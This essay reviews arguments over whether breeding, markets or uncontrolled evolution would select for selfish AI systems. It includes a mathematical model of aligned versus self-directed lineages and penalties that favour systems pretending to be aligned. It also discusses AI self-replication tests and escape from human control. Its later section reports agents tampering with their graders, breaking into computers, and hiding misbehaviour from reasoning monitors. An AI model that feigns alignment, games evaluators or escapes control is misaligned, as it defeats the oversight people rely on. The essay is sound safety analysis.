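Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They mainly object that Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection" partway through. He first shows that it will occur in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then predicts its results from what happens in the wild. Hendrycks knew of the distinction but set it aside, because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

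Dogs are their main example. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they often kill a dog that attacks people or keep it from breeding. Selection has shaped both dogs and wolves, but it has made many dogs less aggressive.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many consider house cats only partly domesticated, because most cats choose their own mates. Commercial AI models are domesticated by this criterion, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

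Domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs for fighting, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI weapon selected for its lethality would be fully domesticated too. Their argument shows that selection need not favour selfishness, because the result depends on what the breeders want.

Whether selection would make machines selfish also depends on what the breeders can detect. Modern AI models are opaque even to their developers, which might make selection effectively blind. Boudry and Friederich answer that people bred animals and plants successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But a breeder can discard a poisonous potato, while a fault in an AI model may cause harm only after people rely on millions of copies.

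A harder case is a model that understands how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. Boudry and Friederich say that this risks making the argument circular, since a model would pretend for its own benefit only if it were already selfish. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

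The charge of circularity seems too strong. Selection never creates the first example of a trait, so a slightly selfish model could arise by accident in training, as a mutation does in an animal. The second point is better, because the trait wouldn't build up if designers regularly caught such models. Whether they would catch them depends largely on how good their tests are.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be likely to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems would resemble domestic animals that have gone feral and breed without people. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but not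 necessarily safer for people.

They also don't discuss a different reason for expecting selfish machines, one that would remain even if their reply to Hendrycks succeeded. Staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so an advanced AI system might do both even if selection had never favoured either.

### Whether customers act as breeders

A company may intend to breed a docile AI model, but it also has to sell the model. Its customers therefore help determine which models have successors, though none of them is trying to shape the future of AI.

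Boudry and Friederich think that competition for customers can make technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents damage an airline's reputation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although some early critics expected competition to erode its safety.

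They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses. A nuclear regulator can focus on known dangers, such as a loss of coolant, but an AI model might help to make a weapon, concentrate political power or cause harm in a way nobody has thought of.

Aviation also differs from AI in that a plane crash harms the airline's own passengers and is hard to hide. If an AI agent breaks the law to make money for its owner, other people are harmed, and the owner may be satisfied with the agent. Customers are good at selecting against faults that they notice and suffer from themselves, but much worse at selecting against harm to others, which is why airlines and power companies have regulators.

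Customers can even spread a trait that none of them wants. Suppose two AI assistants, X and Y, share a market. Of the customers looking for a new assistant, 60 percent choose X because it is better. But Y makes it hard for customers to transfer their files, so only 5 percent of its customers leave each month, compared with 10 percent of X's. Equal numbers switch in each direction once Y has about 57 percent of the customers, and the shares then stay steady. If the larger share brings in more money for developing successors, being hard to leave will help Y's lineage grow.

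Darwin described something similar in farming, where people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. He called this "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A market works in much the same way. It is closer to breeding than to uncontrolled competition, because people decide what to copy and a law can change what they reward. In the example, a law requiring assistants to let customers transfer their files would remove Y's advantage. Without such laws, the results can resemble those that Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich therefore underestimate his argument as it applies to poorly regulated markets, but the argument doesn't show that competition must produce selfish machines.

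### The exchange over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry restarted the argument in April 2026 with a paper on evolvable AI. According to Open Forum, they recognise that catastrophe is less likely as long as people keep a breeder's control. The danger is that an evolvable AI might escape into the ecosystem scenario, in which whatever spreads best persists.

They also think that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. The malaria parasite is dangerous even though it has no brain, and bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without understanding medicine. A drug kills the bacteria that are sensitive to it and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Safety tests could have a similar effect on AI systems if they removed most of the dangerous variants but always missed the same kind, as happened when Ofria tried to stop his digital organisms from copying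 themselves faster.

Their main recommendation, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research put it, is that humans must keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might otherwise replace humans or at least dominate them.

Nobody has this kind of control over open models. Thousands of developers copy and alter them independently, and they don't need permission once they have downloaded the weights. Humans still decide which models to copy and how to alter them, so this isn't the ecosystem scenario, but there is no central breeder either. Complete control would require governments to restrict the release of new open models, which would be controversial, and to recall the copies people already have, which is probably impossible.

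Boudry replied in a commentary in the same journal in July. He and the three researchers agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. He wrote in Quillette that they all want more evolutionary thinking in the debate about AI risk and think the debate focuses too much on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence. Boudry also agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a very serious threat.

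They disagree about how close that threat is. Boudry considers the three researchers' assessment "overstated", because people still decide which AI systems get copied. In their reply, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also have less confidence than Boudry in breeding, because behavioural tests have limits.

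The precautionary principle is a good reason not to wait for proof before acting, but it doesn't determine which measures to take. The declaration refers to cost-effective measures, and whether a measure is cost-effective depends partly on how likely the danger is. Monitoring AI systems for unsupervised copying would be worthwhile even if Boudry is right about the present. Justifying absolute control of all AI reproduction would require a stronger case that the danger is close.

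Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model. This seems sensible because the same model might be unable to copy itself in a chat window but able to do so as an agent with access to money and computers.

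### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI models can perform tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves without help. The success rate rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. However, the institute tested the tasks separately and in controlled conditions, and it is doubtful whether models would do as well in real conditions.

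Completing tasks separately is also easier than completing all of them in a row. If copying required five tasks, and a model succeeded at each 60 percent of the time, it would complete all five only about 8 percent of the time.

For a population to grow, each copy must also produce more than one new copy on average before someone removes it. At a success rate of 8 percent, a copy with time for ten attempts would produce about 0.8 new copies, so the population would die out. With time for twenty attempts, it would produce about 1.6, and the population would grow. Epidemics have a similar threshold. People could therefore stop unsupervised AI systems from spreading without preventing every escape, as long as they found the escaped copies quickly enough.

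Computer worms have been copying themselves without permission for about forty years. In 2003 a worm called Slammer reached most of the computers it could infect within about ten minutes. Worms have caused great damage, but their copies usually don't vary, and they haven't evolved into increasingly capable forms. Programmers write the new versions, and other programmers fix the weaknesses that the worms exploit.

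The history of computer worms shows that rapid copying doesn't necessarily lead to evolution. It is less reassuring about AI agents, which might rewrite their own code intelligently and so produce the useful variation that worms lack. But a worm can fit into a few hundred bytes, while a large AI model needs expensive computers whose owners would probably notice someone else using them. Smaller models would be easier to hide but less capable.

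### When selection favours helping people

AI systems that depend on people might still evolve to help them, as Butler suggested. Lo and Zhao tested this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (draft, November 2026) and found that dependence isn't enough. If an AI lineage helps people become richer and better at running computers, rival lineages benefit as well. But helping slows the growth of only the lineage that does it, so its rivals outgrow it. Helping spreads only if people give more support to the systems that help them.

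The population in the model consists of AI units that each use a fixed amount of computing. In every generation, a unit either provides a service to people or uses all its resources to copy itself. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Each lineage has an inherited probability of aligned behaviour, $f$, which is also the share of its units that behave that way.

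In a normal generation, a self-directed unit leaves $m$ copies and an aligned one leaves $m(1-c)$, where $c$ is the cost of helping. But with probability $p$, a problem such as a fault in its shared weights affects the whole lineage. People then restore each aligned unit with probability $s$ and each self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they direct their help to aligned units.

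Suppose $m$ is 2, helping reduces a unit's copying by 10 percent, failures occur in 5 percent of generations, and people restore every aligned unit and no others. A restored unit leaves one copy.

| Share of aligned units | Copies per unit, normal generation | Copies per unit, after a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.71 |
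| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The fully self-directed lineage has the highest expected number of copies, at 1.9 per unit, but the first failure destroys it. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is highest when half the units are aligned. A lineage with aligned units gives up some growth in normal times in return for help after a failure.

### How accurately people must direct their help

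The insurance is worth less if people also restore self-directed units by mistake, or if the lineage can restore itself. Let $h_H$ be the number of copies that a unit leaves after people restore it, and $h_A$ the number that every unit leaves after a failure without human help. Selection then favours an aligned share of

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left(1-s+\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right)$$

when $s$ is above one half. (If the result is below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1.) The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed units get for free. With the same costs and failures as before, the formula gives these shares:

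| People's accuracy | No self-restoration | $h_A$ is 10% of $h_H$ | $h_A$ is 60% of $h_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 41% | 0% |
| 90% | 38% | 26% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even if the lineage can't restore itself at all, people must be right more than 74 percent of the time for selection to favour any aligned behaviour. If failures happened in only 1 percent of generations, the minimum would be about 92 percent. More reliable AI systems would need less insurance, so people would have to judge them more accurately.

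People can also reward aligned units in normal times. Let $B$ be the reward as a fraction of what a self-directed unit normally earns. Selection favours fully aligned lineages if

$$(2s-1)B \geq c$$

At 90 percent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough to cover a cost of 10 percent. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping a relative if the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of the two animals, exceeds the cost. People's accuracy takes the place of relatedness. This result is more encouraging than the one for insurance, because people wouldn't have to wait for a failure before favouring the systems that help them.

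The model assumes that units of the same lineage choose their behaviour independently. But copies of one AI model may well behave alike, which would prevent a lineage from reducing its risk through a mixture of behaviours. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example without self-restoration or rewards, the threshold between the two is an accuracy of about 88 percent.

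### How the incentive can disappear

An AI lineage might put resources into its own means of recovery instead of helping people. In the model, as soon as those resources protect the lineage more than the same amount put into helping would, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether, so alignment doesn't decline gradually.

Growth can have the same effect even without new technology. Suppose people can restore only a limited number of units, and the AI population grows tenfold. Each unit then gets, on average, a tenth as much human help. If the lineage's capacity to restore itself was initially 10 percent of people's, it now equals theirs, and selection no longer favours any aligned behaviour, however accurate people are.

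People may also stop judging AI systems carefully. Checking them takes effort, and those who leave it to others still get much of the benefit. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans, in which careful people have fewer descendants. This is the least convincing part of their model, because governments and companies can change how they evaluate AI within a few years. But they may also be tempted to leave the checking to others.

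### Whether both populations survive

Selection can favour some aligned behaviour without favouring enough of it. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned units raise the growth rate of the human population and self-directed units lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If there is no limit to this increase, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share is above

$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit}+\text{harm}}$$

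where harm and benefit are the effects of a self-directed and an aligned unit. If an aligned unit does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, at least a third of the units must be aligned. In the middle column of the table above, selection favours some alignment once people's accuracy exceeds 79 percent, but it favours a third only above 94 percent. Between these levels, AI systems continue to provide some services while the human population shrinks towards zero.

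This outcome requires an AI population that can outgrow humans without their help. In the model, AI systems that can't restore themselves can't drive people to extinction, because as the human population declines, fewer people are left to restore AI after failures. The AI population then collapses, and the human population recovers. Butler was partly right, since people have some protection when machines depend on them, even if the machines don't treat them kindly.

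In some cases the result depends on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories from the same starting state, in which AI could restore itself and a larger human population could provide more help. The aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in only 52 percent of them. In one history, five early failures held back the AI population long enough for people's capacity to grow. In another, with only one early failure, the human population declined towards zero.

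Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4 percent of them, rising to 36.4 percent when people also gave a reward of 20 percent in normal times. With more favourable ranges for accuracy, cost, failures and the required share, the figure was 99.7 percent even without rewards. Nobody knows the real values of the quantities in the model, so these percentages aren't forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for estimating the chance that humanity survives.

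### Penalties and the end of control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control AI reproduction directly. Lo and Zhao consider what happens if people use such control to penalise self-directed systems but sometimes misjudge them. In their example, the evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time. Being aligned costs a system 10 percent of its copies, pretending to be aligned costs 15 percent, and escaping human control costs 20 percent. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty:

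| Copies removed as a penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Aligned systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A smaller penalty isn't enough to make alignment worthwhile, and a larger one favours pretence, because evaluators sometimes punish aligned systems by mistake, while the pretenders always pass. Better evaluation would help more than harsher punishment. If the evaluators were wrong 5 percent of the time instead of 10, aligned systems would outgrow the pretenders even at the maximum penalty.

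Lo and Zhao cite two cases of real AI systems behaving similarly. In a 2025 study, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's computers. These cases show that developers don't always get the behaviour they want. People built and ran the agents, so the cases aren't evidence that AI systems have begun to evolve in the wild.

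If people later lost control of AI reproduction, the alignment they had selected for might not last. Suppose people no longer favour aligned systems, and these make 5 percent fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones. After fifty AI generations, which might take one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 percent of its original level.

The decline could also be slow enough to mislead people. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people still favoured aligned systems after losing control, but not strongly enough to maintain the earlier level of alignment. The aligned share averaged at least 87 percent over the first human generation, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20 and 48 percent. The populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels.
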